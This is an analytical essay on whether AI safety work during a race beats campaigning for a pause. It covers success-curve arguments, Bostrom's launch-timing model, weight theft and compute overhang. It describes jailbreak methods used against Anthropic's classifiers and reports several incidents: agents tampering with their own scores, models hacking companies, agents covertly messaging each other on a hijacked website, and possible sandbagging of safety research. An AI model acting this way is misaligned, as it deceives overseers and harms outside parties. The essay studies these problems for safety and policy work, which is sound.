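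Greenblatt hasn't given up on cooperation between states. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names him as one of the people behind the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, published in 2026. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a roadmap for a responsible company under Plan C. The roadmap's writers describe it as a very rough draft.

The probabilities have probably shifted since October 2025. If the company heads who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 meant it, Plan C has become more likely relative to Plan D. Trump's refusal to slow down makes Plans A and B less likely while he holds to it. Both changes favor work inside the leading companies, although a campaigner could answer that opinion can change quickly, as it did that September.

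### Does success rise gradually or only past a threshold?

The most important disagreement is about *c*, the risk that safety work removes during a race. Some pessimists think incremental work removes practically none. In their view, which Karnofsky calls the "logistic success curve", more safety effort barely raises the chance of success until total effort passes some critical level, and then the chance rises sharply. If the world is far below that level, a few more safety measures achieve almost nothing.

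Yudkowsky set out the idea in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, Amber has invested in a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods by themselves, and she worries that its boss does not take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to help, because even raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1 and her advice makes success five times as likely, the odds improve to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%.

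In the worked example, a 40% risk means the odds of success are 60 to 40, and multiplying those odds by 1.0125 lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. When the risk is 99%, the same improvement in the odds lowers it by only about 0.012 points, so work during the race achieves almost nothing.

Someone who puts the risk at 99% also has little to fear from a failed pause, which could raise the risk by at most one percentage point. Suppose they think even a lasting slowdown would only bring the risk down to 90%. Campaigning would still be the better choice if it added about 0.35% to the chance of such a slowdown. This may be why people who are nearly certain of disaster worry so little about the ways a pause could backfire.

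But a logistic curve does not by itself favor campaigning. It is steepest in the middle, so someone who accepts the curve and puts the risk near 40% should think incremental work is unusually valuable. Coral agrees that if the project had a 15% chance of success, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. The two sides disagree mainly about where the world is on the curve, which depends on how hard it is to align AI.

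Coral's arithmetic also applies to politics. If the odds against a worldwide halt are 1,000,000 to 1, campaigners who improve them fivefold will still almost certainly fail. So a pessimist who dismisses incremental safety work needs a separate reason to think that a treaty is achievable. The Second World War, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison, shows that countries can make an enormous effort, but the Allies already agreed that they were in danger.

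Karnofsky rejects the threshold picture. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he aims to reduce risk on the margin, and that he doesn't believe the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for or face almost certain disaster. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tried hard to understand the opposing view and failed. As far as he can tell, it assumes that a powerful AI is bound to optimize the world ruthlessly for something, so that everything is wonderful if that something is exactly what people want and everyone dies if it isn't.

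He thinks an AI could be misaligned, wanting things its developers did not intend, without being determined to seize power. Many people have ugly desires and would take over the world if they could, yet most follow the rules and do useful work. While AIs like this are only about as capable as people, fairly simple precautions might be enough to get useful work out of them. A company could run a huge number of copies at high speed, and in a few months they might do thousands or even millions of person-years of work. They could study how to align more powerful systems, document the dangers well enough to persuade governments, and develop technology for enforcing agreements between rivals.

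Karnofsky expects that if well-behaved AI systems had, say, 90% of the resources, they would usually beat the badly behaved ones, much as the police usually get the better of criminals. Each additional company that adopts decent safeguards then improves the odds a little, so partial measures could add up. He had already argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grew.

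Wiblin pointed out several ways this could fail. Attack may be easier than defense, as it may be with biological weapons. One reckless group could get far ahead of everyone else. Countries afraid of each other might hand military power to AI before they trusted it. Several dangers may also come one after another, so avoiding one does not mean avoiding the rest. If success requires solving four separate problems and each has a 50% chance of being solved, the overall chance is about 6%. Raising one of them to 60% increases the total by just over one percentage point. Karnofsky replied that the problems are not really separate, because AI systems good enough to help with one could help with the others.

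His best evidence was the pace of progress. By July 2025, researchers had had more than two years with models capable enough to be worth studying but too weak to take over, whereas writers had once expected AI to go from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein almost at once. That evidence is weaker now, because Amodei's account of AI progress speeding up drastically from the summer of 2026 suggests that the remaining period of useful, manageable AI could be short.

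Karnofsky also said in 2025 that researchers were looking for ambitious, resource-seeking AI systems and not finding many. That is harder to say after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, although the agents were trying to tamper with their own scores, which is closer to the cheating Karnofsky had already acknowledged than to a bid for power. The evidence has not settled where the world is on the curve.

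### Whose lives count?

A lasting slowdown would also delay whatever good AI could do, which the comparison has so far left out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much people now alive would lose from that delay. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book helped make the danger of superintelligence widely known, compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

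His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about 1,400 more years. If *p* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

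Nobody really has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting while safety work reduces the danger. The best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of an immediate launch and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). During each year of delay, some people die who would otherwise have lived for centuries, but the launch becomes safer for everyone else. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting is not worthwhile. Otherwise, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

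With a starting risk of 40%, as in the worked example, the best delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of about seven years and a 19% risk at launch. If it removes half each year, the delay is under four years and the risk at launch is 3%. If it removes only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch immediately at 40% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

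The seven-year delay depends heavily on the 2.5% yearly death rate, which Bostrom gets by spreading the risk of death evenly over 40 years of remaining life. He also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Most of the deaths that the model places in the next few years would come decades later. With 0.75% in the formula, the best delay in the same example is about 18 years. The true answer is between seven and 18 years, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

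Bostrom's assumptions change the earlier comparison. Suppose the lasting slowdown takes ten years and cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. At his death rate, 78% of the people now alive would live to the end of it, and 90% of those would survive the launch. Each person's chance of reaching the benefits is then about 70%, against 60% in a race. The slowdown is still worth having, but it gains 10 points instead of 30, so a campaign has to raise the chance of a slowdown by about 3.7 percentage points, instead of 1.2, to beat work during the race. A slowdown of more than about 16 years would leave the people now alive worse off than the race.

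The answer is very different if the comparison counts everyone who might ever live. Humanity's survival then matters most, and the deaths that happen during a slowdown do not threaten it. The main danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay carries about a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, and the campaign's break-even point stays near 1.3%. In the earlier timing example, where each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best delay becomes about 36 years and the risk at launch falls to about 1%.

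Binder (2021) weighed the two dangers this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background danger is 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the launch in the example should happen when its risk is about 4.5%.

Binder also raised the possibility that giving better safety techniques to selfish developers who value their own survival does not always reduce the danger to humanity, because such developers should accept bigger gambles than humanity should. Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. If a new technique cuts the starting risk from 40% to 30%, the best delay falls from about seven years to four and a half, and the developer launches at the same 19% risk as before. This happens only if the developer was going to wait for the risk to fall. If the developer would launch as soon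 as possible whatever the risk, the technique lowers the launch risk by the full amount, so safety work may do the most good at the most reckless companies, if they will use it.

Bostrom's later models separate delay before developers can build superintelligence from delay after. Before that point, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the real system exists, he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a pause now would add much less safety than one just before deployment, and speeding up beforehand could even benefit people now alive. He finds a pause relatively attractive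 if a leading company uses up its own lead to take it, but he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that the lead is only a few months.

He expects people to prefer different launch dates. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. The best delay is generally longer if people are more cautious about gambling with their lives or care less about the distant future. But caring less about the future can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

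Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds its position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's introductory note warns that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors, and he left the analysis that counts future generations for later work. Even so, the range of answers is already wide enough to matter. His 97% is also the chance of everyone dying. If an AI takeover left people alive but powerless, his model would count their remaining lives as a success or close to it, while most researchers who work on AI risk would call that outcome a catastrophe.

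### Is the best available choice acceptable?

All of these comparisons rank one option against another. They can show that safety work during the race is the best thing a person can do, but not that companies have any right to impose the remaining risk.

In a 2023 talk, later published as *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris imagined a company close to building AI powerful enough to transform the economy. If the company does nothing, somebody else's AI may cause a catastrophe, but if it makes full use of its own AI, that AI may seize power. He described what the company could do with safety methods that were already available or nearly so.

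By the time he published the talk, he regretted its tone. He thought that if companies followed a plan like his and deployed such AI within ten years, there was something like a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover, which he called "totally unacceptable". He believed that getting advanced AI a decade earlier would bring enormous benefits, but not enough to justify that risk. He thought such a plan made sense only for developers who were already in dire circumstances because society had failed to coordinate.

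He still thought the plan was worth working on, because he expected that something even riskier would probably happen otherwise. In the worked example, cutting the risk from 40% to 15% would be a huge achievement, but 15% would still be an outrageous risk to impose on everybody else. Karnofsky similarly told 80,000 Hours that people will probably get a happy ending even if they do a horrible job, but that they are doing a horrible job and taking far more risk than they should.

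Shlegeris explained how he had lost sight of this. His estimate of the danger used to be much higher, so 10% to 20% felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people more pessimistic than he was. He saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, while somebody else worked on keeping them out of bad situations. That division of labor is reasonable, but it makes it easy for a safety researcher to start treating a bad situation as normal.

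He then suggested that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to reduce the risk to about 1%, instead of settling for about 10%. He thought the main ways to do this were to spread the automation of research over a decade rather than one year, and to find much stronger arguments that the AI systems were safe. Both would take far more time than a company in a close race has.

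Whether the race can be taken as given also depends on who is making the argument. A junior researcher can treat it as a fact because one person's resignation would barely change the chance that it continues, but the head of a leading company can't, because that chance depends partly on what the company does.

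## What can lower the risk while the race continues, and how well does it work?

In the worked example, safety work removes a little more risk than it adds. One company can't reduce the risk much alone, because even if Anthropic aligned its own models perfectly, someone else's AI could still cause a catastrophe. People who work within the race therefore need ways for one company's efforts to change what other companies and governments do.

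80,000 Hours describes several ways Karnofsky thinks risk could be lowered during the race. A frontier developer can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can win recruits by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to match it. It can show the world what the most advanced models do, and it can try out practices that the law might later require. A few committed people inside a careless company can also reduce risk.

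### Filters and the falling safety tax

Karnofsky thinks a company that makes good choices can get very large safety benefits while giving up very little. Even a rival that doubts the danger may adopt a measure that requires almost no sacrifice. Anthropic's filters against misuse are a good test of this idea because the company has published their overhead and how often they fail.

The filters are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anthropic worried most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on almost every question in a subject. To make a chemical or biological weapon, someone with no scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and couldn't tell when an answer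 was wrong. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore expected that blocking universal jailbreaks would significantly reduce the danger.

Their defense adds two models called classifiers. One checks what the user writes, and the other scores the main model's reply as it appears and cuts it off if the score passes a set limit. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers then had a model write example questions and answers for every topic, and added translations and versions disguised with known jailbreaking tricks. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

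According to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype defense against jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A later, more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

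In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and asked the public to attack it. The filters held for five days against 339 people. By the end, four had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. These attackers had advantages that a real criminal would lack. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

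The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation for every request, which is a lot for a company trying to keep up with competitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced that overhead and closed a gap in the old design, which judged questions and replies separately. Attackers had hidden a forbidden question in fragments inside computer code, or told the model to reply in code words, so that the question and the reply each looked harmless. The new design replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the reply together with the question. On its own, this change roughly halved the rate of serious breaches but required 50% more computation than the two classifiers.

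They then added a first check that takes little compute and sent only the suspicious conversations, about a tenth, to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because it triggers a second look instead of a refusal. Finally, they replaced the classifier doing the first check with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes, so the probe adds almost no compute.

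| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious breaches found | Breaches per million attempts | Requests refused in normal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

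A serious breach here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run a model.

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker because there were so few breaches. If it were as easy to break as the last generation, testers would have expected three or four breaches in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which would happen by luck about 12% of the time. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. Compared with the last generation as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their tests, the drop is about a third.

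### Do determined attackers still get through?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thinks universal jailbreaks are the wrong thing to measure. In the comments below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that anybody can jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of effort. That is a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon, so he expects the filters to be at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building one. He accepted that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak. But a determined attacker doesn't need one, and can look for a new jailbreak for each question.

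Others in the discussion challenged Habryka's evidence, a jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent, because the protections Anthropic was describing at the time covered only biological weapons. One of the people behind the example admitted they had missed this. They had later got past the biological filters as well, with a general method that took about 40 hours of work, and the vulnerability was then fixed. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker who sends many failed prompts is easier to catch. Habryka conceded that he might be wrong and said he had thought about jailbreak resistance for perhaps five hours.

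Getting past a model's safeguards can also make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks that hide a question in fragments, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

Tests elsewhere support part of Habryka's case. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compared two models released six months apart. Testers broke the first in about ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. They had still broken every model they tried. The speaker attributed the improvement to effort and investment rather than to smarter models, so a company that makes no effort should not expect its models to become harder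 to break.

Experts working outside Anthropic's prize program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version of the new filters, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So the filters have probably increased the time an attack takes from minutes to between several hours and a few weeks. That will stop people who act on impulse and give the company time to notice the rest, but it will not stop a patient, well-funded group. How much risk this removes depends on how many would-be attackers give up or get caught in that time, and nobody has a good estimate.

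The tax can also go back up. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30. The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, getting past its filters against hacking. The model then found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Weaker models also found the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests.

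Hacking requests are harder to filter than requests about nerve agents because honest programmers ask for the same things as attackers. In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic says the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant, and it expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. So it tries to make attacks narrow or expensive, watches for them and shuts them down. To do this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which it says harms its relations with them. A filter that adds 1% to the computing bill may therefore cost a company much more in total.

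Filters are also mostly a defense against misuse. Karnofsky says weapons built by novices are not among the highest-stakes dangers, and he is unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it got. He thinks some of what Anthropic learned would help if it later tried to build robust defenses against misuse more broadly. Sharma and colleagues suggest researchers could rewrite the constitution to cover misaligned behavior too. That might catch an AI agent that attacks a computer system, but not an AI that behaves perfectly while it waits for more power.

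### Setting a standard that rivals match

Amodei calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top". He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

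This is plausible, because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers who could work at any of them. But the evidence is Amodei's own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

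Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their safety policies. He now thinks that a few employees who believe in the work do something good at one company, and then all the companies race to match the visible parts. If he's right, competition will favor published reports and outside reviews over security fixes that recruits and journalists never hear about.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that other leading companies released their own versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic published the first in 2023, although Anthropic was loosening its own policy by 2025. More recently, Altman promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. Anthropic also says it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how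 serious a jailbreak is.

The filters are a less clear case. OpenAI also has a two-stage system, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and one that uses more compute examines them. OpenAI described it in 2025, before Cunningham and colleagues published theirs, so Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI, or both companies may have had the same obvious idea. Sharma and colleagues also left some details out of their paper to protect the system from attackers, which keeps those details from competitors too.

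The larger problem is that these examples mostly involve companies whose leaders already say they worry about AI. They show that a practice can spread among willing companies within months, but they are much weaker evidence about the developers Karnofsky had in mind when he said that some players just want to win. A promise or a published policy is also much easier to copy than a measure that delays a product.

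Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic then draws its rivals into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks even the best of those safer practices are "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei also says that a company can push others toward safer practices without leading, Mowshowitz sees little need for Anthropic to be first.

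### Evidence of danger and practice for the law

A frontier developer usually has the strongest models before anyone else, so it can look for dangerous behavior early and tell people what it finds. For example, researchers can build *model organisms*, models they deliberately train to deceive, and see whether their tests catch the deception. Karnofsky likes this kind of work because a researcher can tell whether it has succeeded.

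Convincing other people is harder. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model was of little use to someone trying to make a biological weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the *grey zone*, in which a developer can neither show that risk is low nor convince others that it is high. A company that plans to warn the world may spend years without decisive evidence to publish.

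The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, an accident, seems to have moved opinion more than any other event in 2026. Amodei gave it as one of his main reasons for wanting a slower pace. Because it was an attack on an outside company, the public would have learned of it whether or not any cautious developer existed. But candor still matters for incidents that are easier to hide. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Anthropic disclosed that some of its own models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests. It also cites a Reuters story that OpenAI officials kept quiet about a group of agents that took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents.

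Companies can also test rules before lawmakers write them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that research alone could easily take decades to make AI risk management as mature as it is in some older industries. He suggested that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version early, then finding and fixing its faults. Lawmakers could then encourage and build on what worked.

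By February 2026 he reported partial success. Much of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed consisted of requiring developers to have a safety policy something like an RSP. No regulation requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause had come close to passing. He concluded that lawmakers find it far easier to require what companies already do than what no company does yet, and that they care enormously about not slowing the industry down.

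If a safety measure costs little, several companies may adopt it, and a law can then require it of developers who would never have volunteered. Working within the race could therefore eventually affect even a rival with no interest in safety. But if lawmakers require only measures that companies readily accept, the law won't make any developer stop. Amodei's November 2026 proposals go further, since they include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and he describes Anthropic's own first steps as a demonstration.

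### A few people inside a less willing company

Shlegeris imagined ten worried employees at a careless company, where nobody in charge is trying to set an example. Anthropic's experience with filters suggests the difficulties those ten would face. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low and update them. Other staff had to deal with complaints, decide which customers deserved an exemption and make sure that partners who sell the models ran the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made this much progress without something like the RSP, which made the goal official.

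Small mistakes can defeat a filter that otherwise works. During the first test by outsiders, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the filter had flagged the reply, but a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) afterward.

Ten people without their managers' backing could not do all this. They could more easily apply a measure that another company has already made cheap, in a place where no customer will complain, such as the AI agents their own company uses for research. So a small team's prospects depend partly on what the more careful companies publish. Karnofsky adds that outside pressure might persuade indifferent leaders to hire such people, if critics watch what a company does as well as its stated policy.

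### Protecting the models from theft

A trained model consists of its *weights*, a very large set of numbers. Anthropic's classifiers work alongside the model, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Theft would also let a careless competitor skip the years of work that put a careful developer ahead.

Karnofsky says the RSP led Anthropic to expand its security staff and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Frontier model weights are such large files that these limits make them slow to copy out. He thinks this focus was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

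Employees also disagreed about the goal. Some believed Anthropic was trying to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing weights they were authorized to use, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others believed the standard excluded such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the data limits.

Protection against the most capable states is further off. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be powerful enough to require this protection under the old RSP. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cites the research organization RAND, which judged that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably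 require help from national security agencies.

Habryka says he told Anthropic employees this for years and they mostly dismissed it. He thinks the mistake affected people's strategy. When he warned those who wanted to beat China that China would steal the weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing it.

This weakens one of the main reasons for staying in the race. If a rival state can copy the leading model, a company that races to stay ahead also helps the rival advance, and it may have less lead time for safety work than it thinks. The lead still has some value, because a thief gets only the model as it was when stolen and needs a great many chips to run it. But campaigners for a pause can fairly point out that, by Karnofsky's own account, securing the weights against such a state would take something close to a pause.

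Karnofsky now gives more weight to sabotage, such as an insider or a hacker secretly training a model to serve them. Anthropic was still working to prevent theft in November 2026. It was setting up new computing systems to protect the weights while it delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

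### Success without dignity

Karnofsky hopes that AI about as capable as people will do much of the work of making its successors safe. If it does, none of these measures has to align a superintelligence. He calls this scenario "success without dignity" because people handle AI badly and get through anyway. He puts the chance of things going well at roughly 50%, even if humanity stays reckless.

The attraction is how much work such an AI could do. If a company ran 100,000 copies without a break for three months, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, they would do 250,000 years of continuous thinking. A person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so this equals roughly a million person-years of work. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a few months could matter more than all previous work in the field.

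For this to work, the early systems have to be controllable. Karnofsky says that if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, people would be in serious trouble, even if the AIs had different reasons. He expects that many won't try, and that those that do would struggle to coordinate across companies. The German website is a small warning about coordination. Those agents all came from OpenAI, but they found a way to leave messages for one another without being asked.

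People also have to be able to tell good safety research from bad. Some evidence is encouraging for tasks that a benchmark can score. Anthropic reports that Claude, working by itself, trained models to do better on public tests for each of ten kinds of alignment failure without making the models less capable. But there is no reliable score for the failure that worries Karnofsky most, an AI that behaves well until it has enough power. An AI with that plan could also deliberately do slightly worse research on this one problem, and its supervisors would have trouble noticing.

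The period also has to last long enough, and the AI's work has to go into safety. Many research ideas need large experiments, and a million person-years of thought doesn't produce more chips to run them on. The same AI can also be put to work on building its successor, which shortens the time available. Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, which adds a little time. Each company's leaders decide how to divide the AI's labor, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to give most of it to capabilities.

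## How could a half-hearted or short pause make things worse?

Some people who badly want to slow AI down think a failed pause could leave the world in more danger than no pause, which is why *F* was higher than *R* in the worked example. They doubt that a crude or temporary law stopping the race would help, even if a company in a close race gives most of its AI's labor to capabilities.

Karnofsky feared in 2023 that people who campaigned for a full pause would get a partial one. *We're Not Ready* describes several kinds of partial pause other than a ban on only large training runs. Some countries might stop while others carried on. The rules might be so loose that only conscientious people obeyed them, or they might restrict releasing models but not training them. He found it hard to say whether these would be better or worse than nothing.

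In his 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, Bostrom listed fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He attached no probabilities to them, and he noted that a failed campaign might still do some good, such as bringing in money for safety research. How seriously to take each one depends on what would have to be true for it to happen.

### Chips and ideas pile up

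An *overhang* is a stock of chips, data and ideas that builds up while a rule stops developers from fully using it. When the rule ends, they can use it all at once.

Suppose a government bans any training run larger than the biggest so far, then repeals the ban after two years. Companies keep buying chips, because they still have customers to serve, and researchers keep improving algorithms. For illustration, let the computing power available for one training run triple each year, and let better algorithms get 2.5 times as much out of it each year. (The researcher Matthew Barnett cites an estimate close to the second figure, for image-recognition systems.) Effective computing power then grows 7.5 times a year:

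| Time | Largest run without a ban | Largest run with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 years (the ban ends) | 56 | 6.3 |
| 2 years and 3 months | 93 | 93 |

The banned companies still improve their algorithms during the two years, because the ban limits only the size of training runs. If training a full-size model takes three months, they make a fifteenfold jump within three months of the ban ending, when it would normally take 16 months.

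The ban's effect depends on the level at which models become dangerous. If that level is 10 units, companies reach it after a little more than two years instead of about 14 months. If it is 90 units, they reach it at about the same time as they would have without the ban, but nobody has been able to study models between 6 and 90 units.

Belrose's case against a pause rests heavily on such jumps, which she thinks create almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. When progress is gradual, researchers can fix faults in one generation of models before building the next, and they can use models they have already tested to help align new ones. After a sudden jump, they may get only one try. She accepts that governments could lift a pause in steps, but doubts they would do so carefully.

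The example assumes that a ban would not slow chip purchases or progress on algorithms. If chip supplies and algorithms each advanced by only one year's worth in two years, the largest possible run at the end would be 7.5 units rather than 56. That would still be a threefold jump from 2.5 units, but AI development would be a year behind where it would otherwise have been. If progress then resumed at its old speed, the one-year delay would last.

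This assumption matters most for short pauses. By Belrose's own figure, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years but only about 1.7-fold in two. Most of the overhang from a two-year ban would therefore come from companies buying more chips, and they would presumably buy fewer if they could not train bigger models with them.

The overhang of ideas depends on how much computing power researchers need to find better algorithms. If they need large experiments, a limit on computing power also slows algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks small experiments and published insights drive most of this progress. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, one participant estimated that about 90% of it depends on scale or computing power.

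Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast. This is a guess, and nobody has yet stopped large training runs for long enough to test it. If Kokotajlo is roughly right, limiting the total supply of chips would slow research considerably. But a ban on large runs would not limit that supply, and a race that restarted with many more chips would go much faster.

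### The "dry tinder" worry

Tom Davidson examines that second possibility in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress from about 2030, delaying superintelligence to 2040, but the world keeps building data centers. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building large wooden structures inside the city to study it.

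He estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and another 100 times as much by 2040. He also uses a figure he attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Kokotajlo's factor of three instead of five, it would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

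That speed would also make the agreement less stable. A country that cheated might finish before the others could react, and each country might be tempted to go first for fear that another would. The forbidden algorithms would add to the danger, because companies would have to publish their research and a cheat could use the algorithms almost immediately.

How bad this is depends on how dangerous the race already was. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a pause that removed the shortage could allow a fast explosion and raise that risk.

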